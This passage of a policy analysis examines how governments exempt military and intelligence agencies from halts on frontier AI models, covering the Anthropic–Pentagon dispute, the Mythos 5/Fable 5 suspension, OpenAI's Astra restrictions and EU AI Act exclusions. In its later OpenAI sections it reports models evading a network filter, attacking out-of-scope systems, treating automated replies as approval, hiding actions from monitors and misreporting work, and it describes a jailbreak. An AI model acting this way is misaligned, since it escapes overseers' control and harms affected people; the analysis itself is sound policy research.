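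Michael told reporters that by 10 September about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models, and that the Palantir work had moved months earlier. He called the Pentagon's former reliance on one model a mistake, regardless of the dispute. In MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, a spokesperson said that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". Taken literally, this means no waiver was in use by October.

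The Pentagon wrote its waiver within a week of announcing the ban, which suggests that a government will also want one soon after a halt. But this ban arose from a dispute over Anthropic's terms. The government eventually conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so Davies could grant a waiver without exposing anyone to an unusually dangerous capability. Other companies also had comparable models for sale. A halted model might be more capable than any alternative, which would strengthen the military's case for an exemption but also make the exemption more dangerous.

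### Mythos Preview at the NSA

The National Security Agency (NSA), a Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications, was using Anthropic's new Mythos Preview model during the ban, according to an Axios report based on two sources and relayed in The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April and released it to only about 40 organisations because it considered the model's offensive cyber abilities too dangerous for wide release. Later that spring, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use the model and adapt it to particular tasks, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny this.

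Anthropic presented the limited release of Mythos as a defensive cybersecurity project, but the Financial Times described its use by the NSA for offensive cyber operations. One person close to the arrangement said the model would help the agency get into networks in countries such as China and Iran. It is unclear whether the NSA used it in live operations. Such use wouldn't necessarily have broken Anthropic's rules, since the terms for Pentagon users in January 2026 already allowed offensive cyber work.

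How the NSA reconciled this with the ban is also unclear. Davies might have granted it a waiver, or the agency might have relied on the phase-out period, although a period for removing old products is an odd basis for adopting a new one. It might also have relied on Lin's March injunction against part of the ban. White House officials discussed Mythos with Amodei on 17 April, while the Pentagon was still defending the ban in court. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would work so closely with a company it regarded as an intolerable risk.

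The NSA's use of Mythos is closer to the problem of a halted model than the Claude waiver is, because Anthropic had closed Mythos to the public over a dangerous capability. The NSA gained access through Anthropic's access list and could keep it only while both Anthropic and the White House consented. In June, the White House imposed limits on a later model, Mythos 5, and parts of the agency lost access to it, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. A rival government could easily conclude that a formal ban by an intelligence agency's own department may not stop the agency from using a model it wants badly enough.

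### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. In California, Judge Lin suspended the first designation and the wider measures on 26 March. Lin (2026) said the Pentagon didn't have to use Anthropic's products and could lawfully move to another supplier. In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the second designation. It found that the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war outweighed the financial harm to one company, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

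The first law concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found no reason to think Anthropic would do that, and concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. Michael had warned in an internal memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government dropped the main part of this claim once it became clear that Anthropic had no access to deployed copies. MeriTalk reported that Lin's ruling also covered orders by eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

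The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. It held that the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, does not require bad intent, so a model that might fail in combat can be a supply chain risk even if its maker is loyal. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The dissenting judge thought this law, like the first, required bad intent.

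Some of the majority's evidence looks weak compared with the record in California. The majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. In Lin's account, the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from an ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic then worked to fix them. The majority also reasoned that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But a new version would have to pass the Pentagon's own tests before it reached a classified system. Those tests might miss a hidden flaw, so the argument has some force, but it would apply equally to OpenAI, Google and xAI.

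If a government exempted its intelligence service from a halt on a model, and a court followed the majority in asking only whether the decision was reasonable, a challenger would rarely win. The challenger would also struggle to get evidence, because the agency could classify both its need for the model and its record of using it. Domestic courts might therefore do little to reassure other states that an exemption was as narrow in practice as its wording.

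Seventeen former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, asked the D.C. Circuit on 20 October to reconsider. They argued that Hegseth had announced his decision before assembling the reasons for it. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they also warned that developers would hesitate to build in safeguards if the Pentagon could impose the same penalty for any safeguard it disliked. That would also weaken halts, because a developer might hesitate to withhold a dangerous model from its largest government customer. Anthropic had itself asked the court to reconsider by mid-October. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government urged the full court on 18 November to reject Anthropic's request.

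## The June 2026 suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and the return of access for approved users

While the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, the White House was deciding how the government should treat models like Mythos. In the first week of June 2026, it issued an order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release, and a memorandum directing defence and intelligence agencies to adopt such models quickly. A week later, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all customers, and some NSA analysts lost access.

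### The rules in place by early June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose.

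In effect, this is an access list with the government at the top. The order calls for "appropriate" rules on secrecy and use during the 30 days but does not specify them, so it is unclear whether an agency may only test the model or may also use it in its work. The NSA's position is also awkward, because it sets the threshold and is likely to use the models that cross it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence and security institute RUSI, accepts that governments can have legitimate reasons to examine models but criticises a classified threshold that outsiders cannot see.

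The order rules out a mandatory licence for releasing an AI model, but only under its section on frontier models. This did not stop the Commerce Department from using an older export law ten days later.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, concerns the government's own use of AI. Agencies must make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". They must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that their staff depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. The memorandum has no exception for a developer that halts a model because it has found something dangerous. Anthropic already could not switch off copies of Claude deployed at the Pentagon. The memorandum makes this the policy for every national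 security agency, so a developer that wanted an agency to stop using a halted model would have to persuade the agency to do so. The agency could still stop, since the memorandum requires systems that their users can monitor and correct.

The memorandum also requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but an agency head may grant exceptions for up to a year. The head must report each exception in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The one-year limit is an improvement on the Pentagon's waivers for Claude, which had no reported expiry date, but the reports never leave the executive branch. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the two documents as a turn toward more cautious policy. That seems right about the testing of models, but the memorandum pushes for faster access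 for the armed forces and intelligence services.

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public, with heavy safeguards that included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that already gave selected organisations access to Mythos models for defensive security work. By then the programme had grown to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

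A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release. Three days after the release, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, the letter's main term required Anthropic "until further notice" to get a licence before supplying either model to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The law firm HSF Kramer says the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

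The letter still allowed Americans to use the models, but US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Anthropic therefore could not give access to an Indian engineer in Seattle, or to its own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would have to disable both models for every customer. The company later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Because a mistake could bring criminal penalties, disabling the models for everyone was the only safe way to comply.

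Officials' reasons for the suspension emerged gradually and were not entirely consistent. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) carried a report from Reuters, which had seen the letter, that Lutnick feared use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official attributed the directive to another company's claim that it had "jailbroken" Mythos, meaning that it had found a way round the safeguards. The official said the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that officials also thought some of the organisations with access, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms provider, were too close to China.

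Amazon made the jailbreak claim. According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic called the technique narrow and said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It also said that a standard this strict would stop every developer from releasing new models.

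The official who spoke to Axios also said the models had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were "hardened", perhaps within a few weeks. Delaying a dangerous tool so that defenders can repair their networks is sensible, but Mythos was itself one of the best tools for finding flaws and would have sped up the repairs. Defense One (2026) quoted a person familiar with the matter who complained that many federal chief information officers were "arbitrarily blocked" from Mythos while private companies used it.

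The legal basis for the suspension was also uncertain. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Others pointed out that export rules do not cover remote access, and that customers use a model like Fable 5 remotely, on servers its developer controls. Anthropic negotiated rather than sue, which left the question unresolved for any future suspension. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over its loss of access.

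By Sunday 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the next day, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part. Amodei and European leaders attended that week's G7 summit in France, but according to RUSI they did not discuss the directive there.

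### How parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5

The NSA hires only US citizens, so the terms of Lutnick's letter alone would probably not have kept its analysts from using Mythos 5, but they lost access anyway. DiMolfetta reported that some of them received notice on a Friday, apparently 19 June, that their access would end. A US official told The Economist's defence editor that the agency's red teams, which attack their own side's networks to find weaknesses, had been authorised to use Mythos through Project Glasswing. That authorisation no longer gave them access once the programme could not supply the model.

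The cutoff seems to have been an accident. Two weeks earlier, the president had told agencies to make sure that no company could cut off an AI system they depended on. Anthropic then cut one off to obey another part of the same government. Exempting federal agencies in the letter would not have been enough, because the letter did not bar their American staff. The NSA needed a service that Anthropic could keep running for it while shutting down the rest. An exemption from a halt would likewise require setting up a separate server for exempt users or a copy of the weights on the agency's own network beforehand.

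One of DiMolfetta's sources said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements. Those versions presumably included Mythos Preview, which the agency had been using since the spring.

The same week, a much more alarming story about the NSA and Mythos spread online. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, relayed a remark by the agency's director, General Joshua Rudd, that Mythos had got into nearly all of the government's classified systems within hours. Many readers took this to mean that the model had attacked real government networks on its own. The official who spoke to The Economist's editor said Warner had misunderstood Rudd, and that the work was an authorised red-team exercise on internal networks. That correction rests on one unnamed official, and the NSA has not published the results. The exercise may well have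 uncovered serious weaknesses, but it is not evidence that a model escaped its controls, so it gives little reason for a halt and somewhat more reason to let defenders keep the model.

### The letter of 26 June and Annex A

Two weeks after the suspension, Lutnick wrote again, this time to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes the new terms. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in the letter's Annex A, to their foreign staff, or to its own foreign staff. Everyone else remained under the June 12 restrictions. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

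This is an access list in the sense used earlier. The clause on foreign employees made it workable because Anthropic could switch the model on for a listed bank without checking every engineer's nationality. Oddly, the clause also let a French engineer at a listed American bank use Mythos 5, while the French government's cyber defence agency could not use it unless Anthropic obtained a licence for the agency.

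Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable 5 stayed barred. That makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who would use the model, because it could vet a hundred institutions but not the general public, whatever filters Anthropic added. From 26 June, Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, although both run on the same underlying model.

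Press accounts agree that the list of approved users included government agencies. Semafor, which broke the story, reported that it covered more than 100 US institutions, "including major companies and government agencies". *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (Washington Examiner, 2026), based on the newspaper's own copy of the letter, also mentions companies and agencies. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) specifies that the agencies were federal. None of the three reports names an agency. Anthropic described the recipients only as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). GovCon Wire reported that the Commerce Department did not disclose how it had chosen them.

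It is therefore unknown whether the NSA regained Mythos 5 that day. Whether or not it did, the agency had a say in when the public would get Fable 5 back. The day after the letter, Axios reported that other agencies had found Fable 5 safe to return, but that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve it.

### What changed before the controls ended

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's report, that blocks it in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 users see a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, handles the request instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic describes no change to the underlying model.

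Anthropic also tested whether the jailbreak had exposed any capability that other models lacked. Several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried, down to its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the directive looks like an overreaction to the jailbreak, though not necessarily to the fear of diversion to foreign armies.

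The new classifier did not address that fear for Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards by design. The remedy for that model was to limit access to a list of approved users. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, and Axios noted that it wasn't clear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to give designated government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, tell officials promptly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It is also drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would rate jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they enable, how much work an attacker needs to use them, and how easily others could discover them.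 A government could use such a scale to set a published threshold for suspending a model. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first of these measures.

### Who controlled the list, and on what terms

Lutnick signed both letters. Other agencies advised him, and Anthropic could argue its case, but neither Congress nor a court had to approve additions to the list or removals from it. The arrangement also gave the department leverage over other developers. S&P Global reported that Kessler, the head of the department's export control bureau, told a congressional hearing that companies now know it has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the June order. Participation in the order's review is still formally voluntary.

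The published parts of the letter do not limit how those on the list could use Mythos 5. Anthropic supplied the model for cyber defence, so a company on the list would presumably have had to follow the programme's rules. But the Financial Times had already described the NSA using Mythos Preview for offensive operations, so Anthropic's description of the programme as defensive does not establish what a listed intelligence agency could do with the model.

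The only limit on how much the model could be used was the number of names on the list. Neither the letter's quoted terms nor Anthropic's announcement mentions a cap on users, requests or computing power. A listed company with 200,000 employees could in principle have given all of them access, including foreigners.

Checking would have been difficult even for people inside the government, and nearly impossible for anyone else, since the annex is not public. Anthropic could see which accounts were active on its servers. Congress could presumably have asked for the annex, but a foreign government would have had to rely on leaks.

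The list in Annex A had no end date, but it determined who needed an export licence for only four days, until Lutnick lifted the controls. In practice, the government still had some influence over who got Mythos 5. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it had restored the model only to "a set of US organizations" and was still coordinating with the government on readmitting other Glasswing partners at home and abroad. An exemption can evidently affect access even after the restriction it was written for has ended, especially when the developer wants to stay on good terms with the officials who wrote it.

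### Disarmed defenders or unreliable access

The episode can be read as a warning against suspending a model without an exemption. The NSA's red teams lost a tool in the middle of their work. On 22 June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could sharply change cyber threats within months. At the time, four of its five members needed an American licence to use the strongest cyber model. The suspension also froze private developers' automated jobs halfway, and companies rushed to replace Fable 5 with rival models, some of them Chinese.

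But the harm to defenders seems to have been modest. The first approved users were cleared within two weeks, the NSA may have kept an older version throughout, and many civilian agencies had never been allowed to use Mythos. Anthropic found that weaker models could reproduce the work in Amazon's report, which suggests that defenders had substitutes for routine tasks, though not for the hardest ones. Nobody has publicly linked a successful attack to the suspension.

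The second reading, that the list gave other countries nothing to rely on, has better evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and Axios had reported in April that British counterparts of the NSA had access to Mythos through the institute. The directive's reported terms made no exception for either. European officials and other allies told Semafor that they were frustrated by their new dependence on decisions in Washington. RUSI concluded that allied users can lose a frontier model overnight if the United States wishes, and it expects a stronger push for "AI sovereignty" as a result. It cites a European Commission package to build up local AI infrastructure and a group of British companies, including BAE Systems, that plan a "fully sovereign" frontier model. RUSI doubts that such projects will bring real independence. They were under way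 before the suspension, so the directive may have strengthened the motive for them but did not create it.

RUSI also expects poorer countries to turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese, which Washington cannot switch off with a letter. That would make a halt much harder, because every additional country that trains its own frontier model would also have to agree to stop, and nobody can withdraw an open model once it has been widely copied.

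China had even less reason to trust the arrangement. To Chinese officials, the US government would have seemed to declare a model too dangerous for foreigners and then return it to American companies and unnamed federal agencies. The original directive was not designed to give US agencies an advantage, and for two weeks it put them at a disadvantage. But Chinese officials could not have verified that or known whether the NSA was on the list of approved users.

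The two readings are compatible, because the first is about whether to have an exemption and the second is about how to write one. Lutnick could have kept the NSA's access while publishing the names of listed agencies, the criteria for joining and a notice period before removal. He could also have added allied cyber agencies. Disclosing an intelligence agency's access would have been harder than disclosing a bank's, but allies would have learned more from even a count of the government bodies on the list than they did. Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted something closer to this. Neither company liked case-by-case decisions, and Anthropic called for a transparent statutory process.

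### A suspended deployment, with training untouched

The suspension restricted deployment. Lutnick's letters governed who could receive two finished models, and their reported terms did not require Anthropic to stop training them or building successors. Keeping foreign employees away from the models may have slowed some research, but Anthropic had the weights throughout.

The government was also worried mainly about misuse by outsiders, which a better filter or a list of trusted users can reduce. It acted alone on a company within its jurisdiction and did not have to persuade another state to accept the terms. Even then, the action depended on the model being closed. *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) cautions that action after release will not always succeed, particularly with open-source models.

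## Models OpenAI restricted or withheld in 2026, and why the reason for a halt matters

The Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mainly because it feared how outsiders would use them. A developer may also hold a model back because of what the model does on its own. OpenAI acted on each reason in September 2026. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cyber capability, but limited access to the strongest cyber functions to a small group. Later that month it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

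A halt has a misuse trigger if the model is dangerous in the wrong hands, and a misbehaviour trigger if the model does things that nobody authorised. OpenAI made the same distinction when it said that Astra could cause severe cyber harm either through use by a malicious person or by taking unauthorised actions with no malicious person involved. An army or intelligence service that asks for an exemption is claiming that it would use the model responsibly, which is relevant only to the danger of misuse.

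### GPT-6 Astra and the case for a vetted user

OpenAI had good evidence that Astra was dangerous. In tests by OpenAI's experts, the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Another test was built around 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody knew about.

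The public version has safeguards against such use. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber rules, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and separate classifiers monitor for abuse. Organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access received the model first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). For advanced cyber work, OpenAI limited access to "a small group of alpha testers", with wider access for defenders to come later. OpenAI alone controls who is on this list. In the announcement, it didn't name the testers, say whether they include any government agency, or give an end date for the restriction.

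If the danger lies in who uses Astra, the remedy is to choose the users, and a national cyber agency is a better choice than most. Its staff have passed background checks, it answers to a government, and it has to defend networks against criminals and foreign spies who will use the best tools they can get. Withholding the model from such an agency would leave flaws in those networks that others could find.

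The agency may not have long to find them. In mid-2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that two recent open-weight models matched the cyber ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If Astra followed the same pattern, a comparable model that anyone could download would appear between January and April 2027. Two models are thin evidence for a forecast, but the estimate is a reason for defenders to start early. It also suggests when the exemption could end, because reserving a capability has little point once everyone has it.

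Thieves could still steal Astra's weights from a trustworthy agency. They could then run the model without OpenAI's classifiers and could probably weaken its refusals with a little fine-tuning. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that, with their safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra each broke into a well-protected simulated company network in every run they completed. GPT-6 Astra's typical success took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI cautioned that the network had no human defenders and was simpler than most real ones, and that a configuration error had given the models a better starting position than intended.

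Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI now encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the copies of the weights that it saves during training. An agency with its own copy of the model would have to guard it just as well. Spy agencies have lost dangerous tools before, even though classified networks are hard to break into. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely believed to be the NSA's. A month later the WannaCry attack, which used one of them, disrupted hospitals across England.

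Vetting also does little to prevent offensive use. It establishes that an officer is loyal to a government, which may want the officer to break into foreign networks. OpenAI says it is reporting the two V8 flaws to V8's maintainers. If an intelligence agency kept such flaws secret, everyone who uses Chrome would stay exposed, including citizens of the agency's own country. The NSA's reported offensive use of Mythos Preview suggests that this is a realistic possibility.

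Most of the people left exposed would live in countries that had no say in the exemption. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a flaw that OpenAI's agents found in Brotli, a data compression tool used in popular web software. OpenAI disclosed the flaw, and Brotli's developers have since released updated versions. If an American agency had found it first and kept it secret, a bank in Kenya that ran the software would have carried part of the risk without knowing about it, and so could not have objected.

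These objections narrow the case for an exemption but do not defeat it. They are weak when an agency uses the model on the developer's servers to find flaws in its own country's systems and must report those flaws for repair by a fixed date. They are much stronger when an agency holds its own copy of the model and may use it to attack.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the September pause

OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. The company said the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A model with both faults may do more than its user asked and then report it poorly. Restricting access to trusted customers would not have fixed either fault. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI took the further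 step of deactivating an unnamed model that had played a key role in the July break-in at Hugging Face.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) notes that the new version is also at the Critical level for cyber capability. OpenAI evidently judged that the model behaved well enough to sell, although it was still dangerous in the wrong hands. A developer can therefore fix the misbehaviour that led to a halt and still have the same grounds for halting the model over misuse.

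Misbehaviour also led to OpenAI's September pause. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that on 20 September an internal model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It got through a weak network filter to consult an outside chatbot, which its task did not permit. Monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours because the automatic shutdown that staff expected did not happen.

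OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools such as a web browser. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference" on 1 October. OpenAI now trains these models without internet access, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that it will do so until it considers its safeguards adequate.

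None of these accounts says whether the pause covered government customers, but it probably did not. The phrase "internal inference" suggests the company's own use of its models, and Exame notes that the security changes affected research environments, which are separate from the systems customers use. On 29 September, during the pause, OpenAI (2026) updated the system card for GPT-6 Astra, its public safety report on the model, with information about a line of always-on agents that run on it. OpenAI's commercial business seems to have continued as usual, and its defence customers probably kept their service too. If so, they didn't need an exemption, because the pause did not apply to them.

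### What a security clearance can't change

A security clearance is a judgement about a person. Investigators look into the applicant's past, and a holder who breaks the rules can lose a career or go to prison. Clearing the user doesn't change the model's weights, so a model that oversteps its instructions when working for an accountant will probably do the same for a cleared analyst who gives it similar work.

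AISI's experience supports this. As a government body that specialises in testing AI, it should be among the most careful users. Yet in 2026 it disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. It later published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack in that incident.

On 28 September AISI published a more systematic result for GPT-6 Astra. It had tested the model before release in a simulation that touched no live systems, with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that 29.2% of Astra's runs included a completed attack on software outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of its runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never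 did. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say exactly what was in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. AISI's main caution was that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and acted differently because of them. AISI considered it "possible" that Astra could attempt the same thing outside a simulation, and noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block it.

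OpenAI's tests had given the opposite result. It gave models very hard tasks in a simulated environment and checked whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Both organisations' results may be accurate, because their tasks differed and a model can learn to behave well in one situation but not in another. A good result in a developer's test therefore gives an agency only weak evidence of how the model will behave in a classified system that the developer has never seen.

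It also means that a misuse trigger only partly fits Astra. OpenAI limited the model's strongest cyber functions mostly out of concern about users, but an exemption could also expose the agency to the model's own conduct. AISI ran its test with the classifiers off, and an agency might well want them off too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned the safeguards may mistakenly block legitimate tasks, which a military commander is unlikely to accept during an operation. The Pentagon had already complained about refusals, so the exempt version of a model could easily have the fewest safeguards.

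### Why a failure could cost more in classified work

If a model oversteps on an intelligence service's network, its act could look like a decision by a state rather than a company's embarrassing mistake. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. Australia could treat this as an American company's failure. If the agent had been working for the NSA, Australian officials would have had to decide whether an ally was spying on them. A rival government in Australia's position might not have believed that the intrusion was an accident, and during a crisis it might have retaliated before anyone established the truth.

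Secrecy would also make problems harder to correct. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since the Hugging Face break-in. An intelligence agency might be unable to warn a victim without revealing which model it was running and why. Outside review can help even a developer that monitors its models closely. In a pilot review, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. On a classified network, the agency that wants the model may be the only body able to look for such weaknesses.

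### Isolation, narrow tasks and human approval

Supporters of an exemption can answer that an agency doesn't have to give a disobedient model any freedom. It could run the model without tools on a computer with no outside connection, and use it only to translate captured documents, with a linguist reading the results. The model might translate a sentence badly, but it couldn't break into a hospital's computers. Agencies may be better at isolating a model than developers are, because they already run networks that are physically separate from the internet. Exame points out that OpenAI's research systems are not physically separate and keep the connections they need to operate.

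This is a good reply for work of that kind, but it weakens as the work becomes more useful to the agency. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI limited its research systems' outside connections to a few services needed for tasks such as logging in and recording measurements. When it had agents look for ways out, they found flaws in almost every one of those services. The researchers had given the agents code and hints, and OpenAI says the agents found no easy route to the internet that would also have escaped its monitors. Still, the finding shows that even a few necessary connections can be a serious risk. Physical separation from the internet also doesn't protect the other computers on a classified network from the model, and those computers may hold the agency's most valuable files. A cyber command that wants the model to act on foreign networks can't isolate it from them.

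Human approval has similar limits. In AISI's simulation, Astra often sent requests for permission before attacking, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning described the reply as probably automated. A human officer who could refuse would have been a better check. But approval helps only if the officer has time to think and the model describes its plan accurately, and OpenAI had found problems with how GPT-6.1 Astra reported its work. Approval also has to come before the act. In the September incident, a person was looking at the problem within 18 minutes of its start, but the run continued for hours.

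When a model has been halted because it misbehaved, the sensible default is no exemption, with possible exceptions for isolated, read-only tasks whose results a person checks. The agency should have to show that its setup can confine the specific fault that caused the halt, and neither its reputation nor its need for the model is evidence of that.

Refusing an exemption may also do less harm when the fault can be repaired. OpenAI's customers waited less than two months for a replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI was free to keep training, apart from its pause. Under a general training halt, the wait could be indefinite. Drafters might therefore allow supervised corrective training, though inspectors would have to make sure it didn't also make the model more capable.

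## How European AI law excludes defence and national security

The American restrictions on Mythos 5 and Astra let some approved users keep access. Two European legal texts instead use scope exclusions, the broadest form of exemption. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI across the 27 member states. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 members.

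### What Article 2(3) leaves out

Article 2(3) of the AI Act contains the exclusion, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the 2024 text in *Article 2*. Under one clause, the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever type of body a state entrusts with the work. A second clause removes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as someone sells, deploys or uses them "with or without modification exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This second clause applies regardless of who carries out the activity, so it covers a contractor that analyses satellite images for an army as well as the army itself.

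The exclusion also covers systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used there, according to a summary in a 2025 proposal on EU Monitor. For example, the Act does not apply to a system on a server in Virginia if the Polish general staff uses its analysis only for defence.

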